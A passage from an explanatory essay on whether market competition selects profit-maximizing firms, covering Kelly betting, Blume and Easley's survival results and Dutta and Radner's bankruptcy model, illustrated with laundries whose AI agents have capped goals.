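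Fixed prices make this result possible. The fastest-growing firm does not affect what anyone earns, however large it becomes. Each rule therefore keeps earning the same return, as the laundries that reinvested at 8 and 10 per cent did, and the rule with the highest return never loses its lead.

In a real market, the growth of some firms would usually change market conditions, and Nelson and Winter warned that "the relative profitability ranking of decision rules may not be invariant" when that happens. In the model with the $8, $9 and $10 methods, growth lowered the price of a load equally for every laundry, so the ranking stayed the same. But the ranking of hand and mechanized laundries depends on the wage. If mechanized firms take over while the wage is $25, the city needs fewer workers, and the wage may fall. If it falls below $20, washing by hand becomes the cheaper method again. Nelson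 and Winter did not study this problem in a model of the whole economy. Blume and Easley later proved that it can make the textbook prediction fail.

The book's simulations of Schumpeterian competition suggest another way that early results can shape later ones. Productive and profitable firms gained advantages that made further success more likely, while declining firms tended to decline further. Even an industry that began with many equal-sized firms tended to become concentrated, more so when technology advanced rapidly and less so when firms searched mainly by imitating one another.

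In his 2016 retrospective, Winter judged the project a qualified success. He observed that it had influenced research on business strategy, technology and organizations more than economics itself, and he thought its models of markets and its models of deliberation were still "weakly joined". Firms in the market models mostly follow routines the researcher gives them and change those routines by satisficing. Winter conceded that this makes them less intelligent than the models of deliberation imply. This limits how far the 1971 result applies to companies that plan ahead. An owner who can foresee the fall from $10 to $8 might start searching before losing any money.

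Winter is a participant in this dispute and a severe critic of mainstream theory, but he credited mainstream economists with recognizing how powerful self-interest is. He held that a good theory of the firm would explain when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption and when it is not.

### Thresholds that move and ceilings that do not

The satisficing laundries in the small model aim only for a normal profit throughout, but competition raises the performance needed to earn it. At a price of $10, any of the three methods is good enough, while at $8 only the cheapest is. A laundry responds because falling below its profit threshold triggers a search.

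Simon's satisficer can also respond by lowering the threshold, as the house seller did when good offers did not come. An owner who decides that a loss of $1 a load is acceptable will not search, and will keep using the $9 method until the money runs out. Competition makes satisficers efficient only if they respond to disappointing results by searching for a better method before they lower their thresholds.

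The order-filling company's AI agent has a fixed ceiling instead. It washes the day's orders, say 200, and stops, whether the price is $10 or $8. If the company uses the $8 method and its cost per load does not depend on volume, the ceiling does not threaten its survival, because it will cover its costs at any price the market can sustain. Other laundries will buy the machines it does not.

The ceiling becomes dangerous when it raises average cost. Suppose every laundry pays $400 a day for its building and booking system, plus $6 a load. The order-filling company washes 200 loads a day, at an average cost of $8. A competitor that washes 400 loads has an average cost of $7. If firms of that size drive the price down to $7, the order-filling company loses $200 a day. Its agent will not react to the loss, because it has met its goal by filling every order.

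However, if profit falls below the company's threshold, the owner may look for changes, and the agent's cap is one of the first things to reconsider. An agent with a fixed cap can work for years inside a company that adapts. The company is in serious trouble only if the cap stays in place after the losses begin, perhaps because the owner values it for other reasons or because the developer trained it into the model. If a law imposed the cap on every laundry in the city, no competitor could reach 400 loads a day, and the price would not fall to $7.

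## Whether profit maximizers are the likeliest survivors under risk

The laundries in Winter's model knew what each method cost, so the owner with the cheapest method earned the most and could expand the fastest. The third premise, fitness match, assumes that higher profit generally goes with faster growth. This can fail when profits depend on luck. The risky pricing policy, for example, had the higher expected profit but would typically shrink the company.

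### Three players and a repeated bet

Suppose a bet adds 80 per cent to the stake or removes half of it, with equal chances. Players may stake any fraction of their money and repeat the bet as often as they like. A staked dollar becomes $1.15 on average, so a player who wants the largest expected wealth should stake everything in every round.

The first player does this, starting with $1,000. One win and one loss, in either order, leave the player with $900, because 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. Over many rounds wins and losses roughly balance, so the player's wealth typically shrinks by about 5 per cent a round (the square root of 0.9 is 0.949). After 100 rounds, the player's average wealth over all possible histories is more than $1 billion, but the median is about $5. Fewer than one player in a thousand would do as well as the average.

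The second player stakes 37.5 per cent of their wealth each round. A win multiplies wealth by 1.3 and a loss by 0.8125, so a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.056, which is typical growth of about 2.8 per cent a round. If f is the fraction staked, typical growth depends on ½ log(1 + 0.8f) + ½ log(1 − 0.5f), which is highest at f = 0.375.

| Share of wealth staked | Average change per round | Typical change per round | Median result of $1,000 after 100 rounds |
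|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +15% | −5.1% | $5 |
| 75% | +11.3% | 0 | $1,000 |
| 37.5% | +5.6% | +2.8% | $15,400 |
| 18.75% | +2.8% | +2.1% | $7,900 |

A third player also stakes 37.5 per cent, but stops betting permanently after reaching ten times the starting sum, which typically takes 84 rounds. This player never fails. But after 168 rounds the second player typically has a hundred times the starting sum, so the third then holds only about 9 per cent of their combined wealth. After another 84 rounds, the third player's share has typically fallen to about 1 per cent.

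### The Kelly rule

The second player follows the Kelly rule, named after John Kelly of Bell Labs. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire and can still bet on them at even money. He should bet everything he has if the wire is never wrong. Betting everything still maximizes his expected capital if the wire is sometimes wrong, but the first error ruins him. If the wire is right 60 per cent of the time, his expected capital after 20 such bets is 38 times his starting sum, while his chance of having any money left is about 1 in 27,000.

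Kelly showed that this gambler's capital grows fastest if he stakes a fraction of it equal to the chance of a right message minus the chance of a wrong one, here 20 per cent. With probability one, he will eventually get ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) adds that the ratio of their fortunes grows without limit.

Kelly's rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Repeated bets multiply a gambler's capital, so they add to its logarithm, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Kelly stressed that the logarithm has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

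He also described a case where maximizing the expected gain is correct. If the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected gain, because his results add up instead of multiplying. A laundry is in much the same position if its owner takes out all the profit every year and gives its AI agent the same budget again, as long as a bad year cannot close the business.

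The conflict between average profit and growth also nearly disappears when each bet is small. A player who stakes 1 per cent of their wealth on the example bet gains 0.150 per cent a round on average and 0.148 per cent typically. The most profitable rule would therefore hardly differ from the fittest one across thousands of small decisions about detergent and delivery times, but the two could differ on whether to put half the company's capital into a second site.

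A player who misjudges the odds can easily stake too much. Suppose the player thinks the chance of winning the example bet is 50 per cent, but it is only 45 per cent. Staking 37.5 per cent then gives typical growth of only 0.4 per cent a round, while staking half as much gives 0.9 per cent. The professional gambler Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet on Hong Kong horse races, staked less than the full Kelly amount partly for this reason.

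In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to maximize the long-run growth of a betting fund over a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season, using real bookmakers' odds. Every model lost money on average over five attempts, and several went broke in some of them. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8 per cent. The agents had to bet on each of 120 match days, but a penny was enough, so an agent could have limited its losses to £1.20 of its £220, or about half a per cent. Newer models may do better, but telling an agent to pursue growth does not guarantee that it will choose the stakes that produce it.

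### Selection for growth of wealth share

Kelly's gambler faces the same odds however rich he becomes, but in a market, prices depend on who has money to spend. Blume and Easley modeled this in 1992, with assets that each pay out in only one possible state of the world, such as a wet summer. Every investor has a rule for how much wealth to save and how to divide the savings among the assets. They found that the market selects for the rule with the highest expected growth of wealth share, with growth again measured in logarithms. If only one investor uses that rule, that investor eventually holds all the wealth, and prices become what they would be if nobody else traded.

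Suppose summers are wet 60 per cent of the time, and investors can bet on a wet summer or a dry one. Two investors start with $100 each and reinvest everything. The first always puts 60 per cent on wet and 40 on dry, while the second puts 80 on wet and 20 on dry. After each summer, those who bet on the correct outcome divide all the money in proportion to what they bet on it. If the first summer is wet, the first investor has $86 and the second has $114. If it is dry, they have $133 and $67. Each wet summer multiplies the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's by 0.75, and each dry one doubles it. After six wet summers and four dry ones, the first investor holds 74 per cent of the wealth, even though that investor's share fell in six of the ten years.

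Economists often call the first investor's rule "betting one's beliefs". Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues (2002), in *Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies*, extended the result to markets that lack a separate asset for every possible state. In their model, an investor who divides wealth according to the assets' expected relative payoffs eventually owns everything, provided this rule stays different enough from holding a slice of the whole market. An investor who holds such a slice keeps a constant share of the wealth, so competitors cannot drive that investor out.

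Rational investors need not try to increase their share of wealth. Two investors might choose identical assets, but one saves 95 per cent of their wealth each year and the other saves 90 per cent because they would rather spend sooner. Both are rational, but after 50 years the second will hold only 6 per cent of their joint wealth. Even among investors who save equally, some rational ones choose portfolios that grow too slowly, and Blume and Easley showed that investors who follow irrational rules can drive them out.

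Errors that shrink over time can also drive an investor out of the market. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compared learning algorithms by regret, meaning how far an algorithm's growth falls short of what the best fixed rule would have achieved. They proved that an investor survives only if its total regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. If an algorithm's growth falls short of a competitor's by 1 per cent in period 100, 0.1 per cent in period 1,000, and so on in inverse proportion to the period number, the shortfalls add up without limit and the algorithm's share of wealth tends to zero.

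One possible defence of players who stake everything is that they might do well as a group. If 1,000 of them bet independently, after ten rounds they will together hold roughly four times what they started with, compared with 1.7 times for 1,000 players who follow the Kelly rule. A few lucky players will hold most of the first group's money. Bradford DeLong and three colleagues used a similar argument in 1991 to explain how traders who take too much risk could survive as a group.

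Blume and Easley replied in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) that, in this argument, the number of traders grows without limit before any time passes. With any fixed number of traders, every individual's luck eventually evens out and the risk-takers' combined share tends to zero. This answers the claim about the long run, but that may be far away. In the example, the 1,000 players who stake everything would very probably still be ahead as a group after 100 rounds. The largest firms in a young industry could therefore include many that took reckless risks and were lucky.

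### Why a profit-maximizing firm eventually fails

The investors in Blume and Easley's model can become very poor, but they do not go bankrupt. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied firms that can go bankrupt. They concluded, contrary to Friedman, that a firm that maximizes profit is certain to fail in finite time, while many other firms have a chance of surviving forever.

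Earnings in their model follow a diffusion, the continuous-time version of a random walk with a trend. Average earnings are m a year and the variance is s. The firm adds its earnings to its capital and pays its owners and investors out of that capital. It fails the first time its capital reaches zero.

The result depends on how profit is defined. Dutta and Radner defined it as the expected present value of the firm's payouts to investors. They rejected the present value of earnings as a definition. A firm maximizing that would pay out nothing, because a bigger reserve postpones failure, and its investors would never receive any money.

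A manager who maximizes this quantity has to decide whether each dollar is worth more inside the firm or outside it. When capital is low, an extra dollar may prevent a failure that would end all future payouts, so it is worth more than a dollar. As the reserve grows, the extra protection matters less, until keeping another dollar is worth exactly one dollar. Dutta and Radner call this level of capital b*. Below it the firm pays out nothing, and above it the firm pays out the whole excess immediately. (They assume decreasing returns to capital, so the firm cannot keep finding equally good uses for more money.)

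For a firm that cannot change m or s, their appendix gives an exact formula. Let r be the interest rate, and let θ and −λ be the positive and negative solutions of ½sx² + mx − r = 0. Then

b* = 2 ln(λ/θ) / (λ + θ).

A laundry that earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, makes a loss in about three years out of ten. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, b* is about $574,000. With that much capital, the laundry has expected payouts worth $1 million today and will fail after about 28 years on average. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the owner values future payouts more and keeps $838,000 in reserve, which extends the laundry's expected life to about 121 years but does not prevent it from eventually failing.

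Failure is certain because the reserve never exceeds b*. Each time capital returns to that level, there is some chance that a run of losses will exhaust it before it recovers to b* again. If that chance were 5 per cent per cycle, 36 per cent of firms would survive 20 cycles and 0.6 per cent would survive 100. Surviving one cycle does not make the next one safer, because the firm has already paid out the extra money from its good years.

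However, when Dutta and Radner let managers choose among projects, the profit maximizer is very cautious close to bankruptcy and chooses the project with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. It takes more risk as its capital grows, and when its capital reaches b*, it chooses the project with the highest average earnings regardless of variance.

Now suppose a second laundry has the same earnings and the same $574,000, but pays out a constant $80,000 a year. It keeps $20,000 a year on average, so its reserve tends to grow and failure becomes less likely over time. If w is the yearly payout, y is the starting capital and w is less than m, the probability that such a firm never fails is

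1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s].

For the second laundry, this is 44 per cent, and with twice the starting capital it would be 68 per cent. The second laundry lasts longer, but its expected payouts are worth only about $639,000 today, compared with the maximizer's $1 million.

### How firms that retain more find investors

Friedman could reply that nobody would finance the second laundry. For each dollar of starting capital, it offers payouts worth $1.11, while the maximizer offers $1.74. If investors could put all their money into firms as good as the maximizer, the second laundry would never open.

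Dutta and Radner answer that firms differ in productivity, and the best ones cannot absorb all the available money. Investors therefore also finance less productive firms, and the least productive firm that gets funds determines the return investors can demand. That firm has to maximize profit to attract money, but a more productive firm can offer the same return without maximizing. If investors can get only $1.10 elsewhere, the second laundry's $1.11 is enough to attract them.

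In the paper's example, investors lose nothing by backing an entrepreneur who puts the firm's survival ahead of profit. Suppose a firm could generate $1.50 of payouts per dollar invested and the market requires $1.20. A profit-maximizing entrepreneur would give investors 80 per cent of the payouts and keep the rest. A survival-minded entrepreneur pays investors the same amounts on the same dates but leaves the remaining 20 per cent in the firm instead of taking it as income. When a run of losses would have bankrupted the maximizer's firm, this firm may still have a reserve. It then switches to a steady payout below its average earnings, which gives it a positive chance of lasting for ever.

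If there are enough of the most productive firms to use all the available funds, investors finance only maximizers and the reply on Friedman's behalf succeeds. But all the firms that investors have selected will eventually fail.

### The population in the long run

Dutta and Radner then let a new group of firms enter in every period. Suppose each year ten profit-maximizing laundries open with $574,000 each, along with one other laundry that will last forever. The maximizers last 27.5 years on average, so their number settles at around 275. The number of permanent laundries rises by one every year without limit, so maximizers become a negligible fraction of all firms.

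In this example, the permanent laundries need about 275 years to match the maximizers in number and 2,750 years to outnumber them ten to one. These times depend on the figures chosen, and the theorem doesn't specify how long the change takes. If a real industry lasts fifty years, it could consist mostly of maximizers throughout. Both this argument against Friedman and his argument for maximization therefore depend on the sixth premise, that there is enough time.

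The theorem also concerns how many firms survive, not how much wealth they hold. Dutta and Radner mention a related model in which most of the remaining firms aim at survival, but the few profit maximizers left hold most of the wealth. Owners may be satisfied with a maximizing firm that pays them well for 28 years and then closes. They and its other investors keep the money it paid out and can use it to finance new firms.

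Refinancing could change the result. If investors always put new money into a failing maximizer, it will survive, though it will need rescuing repeatedly. Dutta and Radner expect that if each rescue costs more than the last, the owners will eventually prefer to sell the assets. Friedman had worried that outside money would preserve firms that fail to maximize, but in Dutta and Radner's model the maximizer cannot last without outside money.

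Two other objections concern imitation and takeovers. If competitors could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would have no reason to accept less than its full return, and only maximizers would get funds. Any delay in copying leaves some room for firms that don't maximize. A manager who accumulates a large reserve could also face a takeover, because shareholders might prefer to have the money. Dutta and Radner think this threat would depend on the cost of a takeover, including the loss of the managers' knowledge, and might reduce hoarding without ending it.

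A more serious limitation is that the firms in Dutta and Radner's model compete for investors' money but not for customers. A laundry that pays out less does not use its reserve to cut prices, and no other firm's growth reduces its earnings. They report that in their preliminary work on competition for customers, maximizers were certain neither to survive nor to fail. The theorem therefore shows that Friedman's conclusion does not follow from bankruptcy and competitive finance alone, but not that maximizers fail in every competitive industry.

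Dutta and Radner disagree with Nelson and Winter partly over definitions. Nelson and Winter equate profit with earnings, and Dutta and Radner agree that the market would select profit maximizers in a fully rational version of that model. In both accounts, a firm that maximizes its earnings and retains them has a good chance of surviving. In Dutta and Radner's model, firms fail when they follow the policy that serves investors best.

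Some people give up expected payouts to keep a business alive. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) had subjects withdraw earnings from a cash reserve that fluctuated as in Dutta and Radner's model. When the profit-maximizing policy also gave high odds of survival, subjects moved decisively towards it. When the two conflicted sharply, they kept too much cash in reserve, even with experience. Changing the feedback, the numbers and the description of the task did not eliminate the hoarding. Ordinary risk aversion does not explain it, because Oprea's supplement to the article shows that hoarding exposed subjects' earnings to at least as much risk as the optimal policy would have. This supports the assumption that some entrepreneurs would retain more than a profit maximizer, although a laboratory experiment cannot show how common such entrepreneurs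 are in real firms.

### Reserves and stake limits compared with capped goals

In these models, limiting the size of its risks and keeping reserves help a firm last or grow. A deployer could forbid an AI agent to risk more than a set fraction of the company's capital on any one decision. If the agent would otherwise pursue the highest expected profit, this limit could make the company grow faster in the typical case, even though it would lower expected profit. Reserves depend mostly on the owner, who decides how much of the profit stays in the company.

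By contrast, capping the goal only made the third player's share of wealth fall in the betting example, since that player already limited every stake just as the second did. The player could stop betting at no further cost, but a laundry that has filled its orders still has to pay rent, so it can still fail after reaching its target.

A capped goal has no advantage in Dutta and Radner's model either. The profit maximizer stops accumulating once its reserve reaches b*, but it still seeks as much in payouts as it can get. Its survival-minded competitors last longer because they keep adding to their reserves without limit.

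Capping an AI agent so that it stops after filling the day's orders could make the laundry that pays out $80,000 a year less likely to survive. If the cap reduces average earnings from $100,000 to $90,000, the survival formula puts the laundry's chance of never failing at 25 per cent, down from 44. The owner could restore the original chance by taking out only $70,000 a year. The cap could also offset the effect of lower earnings on survival by keeping the agent away from risky contracts, but it would have to halve the variance of earnings.

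## How changing prices and outside investors can protect non-maximizers

In Dutta and Radner's model, one firm's growth never affects what another firm earns. Nelson and Winter had warned that growth could change which decision rule is most profitable. Blume and Easley followed up on this warning in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) with a model of a whole economy. They left out risk to isolate the effect of prices.

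In the model, workers supply inputs, such as hours of work, and every firm has a single owner. Each period the owner receives the firm's revenue, spends part of it on consumption and the rest on inputs, which become finished goods one period later. Owners cannot borrow or invest in one another's firms, so firms grow only from retained earnings. Each firm follows a fixed decision rule that may or may not maximize profit. Its owner foresees all prices correctly and chooses the best amount to reinvest given that rule. Keeping the rule fixed separates selection from learning, although an owner with such foresight would presumably replace a bad rule.

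### When a lower return drives a firm out

The model supports Friedman on one point. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a lower return on its capital, that firm's share of all capital tends to zero. The firms need not be in the same industry, so a bakery could drive out a laundry. If two firms use the same technology and only one maximizes profit, the other will vanish if it keeps falling short by at least some fixed proportion, even if it does so only occasionally. (The proof assumes that the weaker firm does not earn increasing returns on additional investment.)

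Nobody forces the losing owner to close. The owner gradually spends the capital because reinvesting it earns too little to justify spending less today.

Patience matters because the theorem multiplies each firm's return, R, by its owner's discount factor, β. R is the amount that one more dollar of investment brings in, such as $1.10, and β is the weight the owner gives to satisfaction next year compared with this year. Firm k vanishes if, for some other firm h, the product of the ratios (βₖ × Rₖ) / (βₕ × Rₕ) over all periods tends to zero.

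A more patient owner can therefore make up for a worse decision rule. Suppose the profit-raising laundry turns each dollar into $1.10 and the order-filling laundry turns it into $1.08, as in the earlier example of different growth rates. An owner with logarithmic preferences reinvests a share of revenue equal to their discount factor. If the profit-raising laundry's owner has a discount factor of 0.90, each dollar of capital becomes 99 cents a year later. If the order-filling laundry's owner has one of 0.95, each dollar becomes almost $1.03. If the two laundries start with equal capital, the order-filling one will have 86 per cent of the total after 50 years. Selection could eliminate the only maximizer in a market this way.

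The sole supplier of a good that people cannot do without is also safe, whatever rule it follows. Suppose a city has one ironing firm, and customers spend $10,000 a day on ironing at any price. If the firm shrinks from 2,000 shirts a day to 1,000, the price doubles from $5 to $10. The firm takes in as much as before but buys half the inputs, so its return on capital doubles. However wasteful the firm is, its return will eventually rise enough to stop it shrinking. This protection ends when another firm becomes able to supply ironing.

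### Profits that never settle

Even if only maximizers survive, the market may not behave as the textbook predicts. Blume and Easley showed this with two firms that both maximize profit. The firms' two products are called washing and ironing here. In an hour of work, the first firm produces 1 unit of washing and 0.1 of ironing, while the second produces 0.001 of washing and 1 of ironing. Customers want the two services together, much as people want left shoes with right ones.

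If x is the amount of washing and y the amount of ironing, customers value the combination at (x^r + y^r)^(1/r). A lower r means that one service is a poorer substitute for the other. The firms' shares of capital settle at the levels the textbook predicts when r is above −1.49, but do not settle when r is below it. At r = −1.49, a 1 per cent rise in the price of ironing relative to washing makes customers reduce their relative use of ironing by only about 0.4 per cent.

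At r = −2, the washing firm should have 54 per cent of the capital, but its share ends up alternating between about 36 and 79 per cent. When it has 36 per cent, washing is scarce and expensive, so the firm's capital grows by 120 per cent. In the next period there is far too much washing, so its price collapses and the firm loses 55 per cent of its capital, while the ironing firm gains. By the formula above, customers get a combination worth 15 per cent less than the textbook one in one period and 27 per cent less in the next. At still lower values of r, the cycle repeats every four periods, then every eight, and eventually becomes chaotic.

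Both owners foresee each loss, but they have nowhere else to invest. The example therefore supports Koopmans's doubt about the textbook equilibrium without contradicting the claim about elimination. Blume and Easley proved that if every technology remains in use and the economy settles down, it settles at the textbook equilibrium.

### How two inefficient firms can outlast two efficient ones

The elimination claim can also fail with four firms. In Blume and Easley's next example, firms 1 and 2 are efficient specialists, while firms 3 and 4 are inefficient but less specialized. An hour of work split 89 to 11 between firms 1 and 2 yields 0.9 units of washing and 0.195 of ironing. An hour at firm 3 yields the same amount of washing but only 0.15 units of ironing. A 26 to 74 split between firms 1 and 2 likewise outproduces firm 4.

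When washing and ironing are moderately complementary, only the efficient firms survive. Firm 4 survives alongside them once r falls below about −1.78, and below about −7.64 only the two inefficient firms remain. The table shows why for r = −8. Firms 3 and 4 hold nearly all the capital, and the market alternates between a shortage of washing and a shortage of ironing.

| Firm | Washing per hour | Ironing per hour | Growth factor when washing is scarce | Growth factor when ironing is scarce | Growth factor over both periods |
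|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (efficient) | 1 | 0.1 | 2.01 | 0.49 | 0.985 |
| 2 (efficient) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| 3 (inefficient) | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 4 (inefficient) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 1.35 | 1.00 |

Firm 1 has a higher average growth factor than firm 3, 1.25 compared with 1.19. But a specialist's large losses outweigh its large gains, as with the risky pricing policy. Here the fluctuations come from the firms' own growth rather than from luck.

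This is consistent with the theorem about equally patient owners, because neither specialist consistently earns more than firm 3 or firm 4. If firms 1 and 2 merged, the new firm could move capital between washing and ironing as needed. It would then always earn more than either inefficient firm and drive both out.

The same fluctuations can keep better methods from entering a market. Suppose only firms 3 and 4 exist and an entrepreneur discovers firm 1's method. In Blume and Easley's simulations with strongly complementary goods, the entrepreneur loses all the capital invested, even if they start with a third of the economy's capital.

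These results depend on unusually rigid demand. At r = −7.64, a 1 per cent change in relative prices changes relative use by only about 0.12 per cent. Firms in the model also cannot borrow, hold stocks of finished goods or gradually change what they produce, though each of these could dampen the cycle. Blume and Easley doubt that learning would solve the problem, because even if every firm learned to maximize profit, one kind of firm could still end up with too much capital and another with too little.

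The stable ranking premise is most likely to fail when firms sell different things that customers need together. By contrast, two laundries that wash the same clothes with the same machines and workers face the same prices, so the one that washes less per hour of work does worse whether washing is scarce or plentiful. If an AI agent's limits make one laundry less productive in this way, price changes will not protect it.

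### When investors can choose among firms

The losses in the washing and ironing example continue because no one can move money from one firm to the other. Blume and Easley therefore added a market in which owners can lend, borrow and invest in any firm. If all owners foresee returns correctly, they invest only in the firms with the highest return. As long as each technology has at least one firm that maximizes profit, non-maximizers get no money and never open, and the economy follows the textbook path from the start.

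Friedman's conclusion is then correct, but not because of selection. Blume and Easley write that "the market gets it right from the outset." Their result assumes that investors make no mistakes, which is as demanding as the assumption about firms that the selection argument was meant to justify.

A non-maximizer can raise money only if some investors misjudge it. Selection then acts on the investors, and firms grow or shrink with their backers' wealth. A badly run laundry can stay open as long as the investors who misjudge it have money. Friedman treated this kind of outside rescue as an exception. Whether it can last depends on whether mistaken investors eventually lose their wealth.

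In one of Blume and Easley's examples, outside investment can keep a wasteful firm in business. The economy has the same washing and ironing firms as before, with r = −3, and a third firm that produces only 0.8 times as much as the ironing firm from the same inputs. One investor always expects the prices that would hold if everybody forecast correctly. The other always puts 87.5 per cent of their investment into the washing firm and 12.5 per cent into the wasteful third firm. The first investor eventually gets all the wealth only if they start with more than about 99.94 per cent of it. Otherwise the second investor's share ends up fluctuating between roughly 29 and 62 per cent, so the wasteful firm always has money.

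The first investor's forecasts are correct only when everybody else shares them. This investor expects equal returns from the washing and ironing firms, so does not care how to split money between them. The split in the example leaves too little capital in washing, which makes washing the better investment. The mistaken investor happens to have most of their money in washing, and the profit more than covers their losses on the third firm. Blume and Easley chose the first investor's split to produce this result, and they note that with other choices the first investor would win from any starting point. The example therefore shows that mistaken investors can keep a bad firm open, but it cannot show how often they do.

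An investor who forecasts correctly no matter what other people do fares better. In these examples with logarithmic preferences and equal patience, such an investor drives out anyone who keeps backing non-maximizing firms. However, Blume and Easley consider such foresight implausible. Suppose a mistaken investor moves all their money from one firm to another every thirteenth period. The correct investor has to anticipate this and move just enough money the other way to keep the two firms' returns equal. Assuming that someone can do this does not explain how anyone could have learned to do it.

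### Following past returns

Outside money can also come from people who choose investments by looking at recent results. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) modeled noise traders, investors who mistake meaningless signals for information. Two assets pay identical, certain dividends, but only one can change in price, and the noise traders' shifting moods make that price unpredictable. Well-informed investors know when the asset is too cheap, but they buy less of it than they otherwise would because they will have to sell it soon, and the noise traders may be even more pessimistic by then.

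The noise traders can therefore earn more on average. Their unpredictability keeps the price low and the return high, and if they are usually optimistic, they hold more of the asset. But their optimism also pushes the price up, and they tend to buy when other noise traders are buying, both of which reduce their returns. They earn more only if they are moderately optimistic on average. De Long and colleagues warned that a higher average return does not guarantee survival, as the example of the player who staked everything shows.

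They then considered what happens when newcomers copy successful investors, as a pension fund might when choosing a money manager. If newcomers look only at recent returns, noise traders take over the market when their initial share is above a certain threshold and practically disappear when it is below. If dividends are also uncertain and few newcomers switch strategy at a time, noise traders keep a positive share on average. Their influence declines if newcomers also consider the risk behind the returns. Whether competition favors noise traders can therefore depend on how newcomers judge past performance.

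A second article, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991), looked directly at the wealth of noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary but do not affect prices. Some misjudgements of this kind make them nearly certain to end up with a large share of all wealth, even though they take too much risk and spend more. Blume and Easley object that traders with most of the wealth would surely affect prices. Prices would then reflect their mistakes, and better-informed investors might profit at their expense.

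### A survival index for investors

To find out whether investors with mistaken beliefs lose their wealth, economists had to model investors who influence prices and choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, did this and found that among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately become the most prosperous and drive out those who do not. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that whenever the division of consumption is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing, only patience and beliefs determine who survives.

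Complete markets produce such a division. A market is complete if investors can trade claims on every possible circumstance. For example, someone who expects a wet summer can buy a claim that pays only if the summer is wet. In incomplete markets, investors cannot make some of these bets.

Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index. For an investor with discount factor β, it is

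log β − Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the true probability of each outcome, q is the probability the investor assigns to it, and Σ means adding up over all outcomes. The second term is the relative entropy, which is zero for correct beliefs and grows as beliefs get worse. Any investor whose index is below somebody else's will vanish.

Suppose again that 60 per cent of summers are wet. An investor who knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.0513. Another investor believes that 70 per cent of summers are wet, an error that lowers the index by 0.0226. If this investor's discount factor is 0.97, the index is −0.0530, and the correct investor drives out the mistaken one in the long run. If it is 0.98, the index is −0.0428, so the mistaken investor drives out the correct one, and the prices of bets end up reflecting a 70 per cent chance of a wet summer.

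Selection can even make prices less accurate. With logarithmic preferences and equal patience, the price of a claim that pays a dollar if the summer is wet is the average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose 60 per cent of summers are wet, but one investor believes the figure is 50 per cent and an equally rich one believes it is 80 per cent. The price starts at 65 cents, close to the correct 60. The first investor's beliefs are closer to the truth, as measured by relative entropy, so that investor ends up with all the wealth and the price falls to 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when a market selects the most accurate investor, it loses the accuracy it could gain from opposite errors cancelling out. The paper looks for conditions under which letting some investors' beliefs depend partly on the market consensus can avoid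 this loss.

### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The survival index does not depend on how much risk an investor likes to take, even though taking too much ruined the player who bet everything. Unlike that player, the investors it describes choose both their savings and their bets to suit their own preferences.

In a complete market, people buy more consumption for the circumstances they think likely and less for those they think unlikely. They keep trading until the satisfaction from one more dollar, weighted by patience and by the believed probability of the circumstance, has the same ratio between any two people in every circumstance. If c is consumption and u′(c) is the satisfaction from one more dollar, then for investors 1 and 2 after t years,

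u′₂(c₂) / u′₁(c₁) = constant × (β₁/β₂)^t × (P₁/P₂),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each investor originally gave to the events that have actually happened.

Suppose the first investor believes that 60 per cent of summers are wet, the second believes that 70 per cent are, and both are equally patient. After 100 summers, of which 60 were wet, P₁/P₂ is about 9.6. After 500 summers with the same proportion wet, it is about 80,000. Total consumption is limited, so the ratio can keep growing only if the second investor's consumption falls towards zero.

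Attitudes to risk affect how fast the mistaken investor vanishes. With logarithmic preferences and an equal start, the correct investor consumes 9.6 times as much as the other after 100 years. If both are more cautious, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 4 instead of 1, they make smaller bets. The correct investor then consumes only 1.8 times as much after 100 years and 17 times as much after 500. The mistaken investor vanishes in both cases, but a firm that depends on this investor's money could last for centuries.

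The result relies on the limit to total consumption. If the economy grows forever, survival also depends on what Blume and Easley call the curvature of preferences. In a preliminary draft, *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, Massari (2014) replaced a finite number of investors with a continuum and found that attitudes to risk could again affect survival, and that the market sometimes selects against people with correct beliefs. In those cases, the winners' beliefs happened to fit events just as well, so prices still become accurate.

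### When nobody can bet against a mistake

In an incomplete market, an optimist can drive out a better-informed investor by saving more. Blume and Easley give an example in which two equally patient investors can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, but the optimist believes it triples their money. Given their preferences, investors save more when they expect a higher return, so the informed investor saves 25 per cent of their wealth each period and the optimist saves 37.5 per cent. Both earn the same actual return. If they start with equal wealth, the informed investor's share of their combined wealth falls to 16 per cent after four periods and below 3 per cent after nine.

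The informed investor makes no mistake and is content to spend more now. But knowing the true return does not help, because no available claim pays off when the asset fails to triple. If the two investors could bet on whether the asset triples, the optimist would lose. Preferences matter here, unlike in a complete market. With logarithmic preferences, expected returns would not affect saving, and Blume and Easley credit Sandroni with observing that investors with such preferences and correct expectations do well even in incomplete markets.

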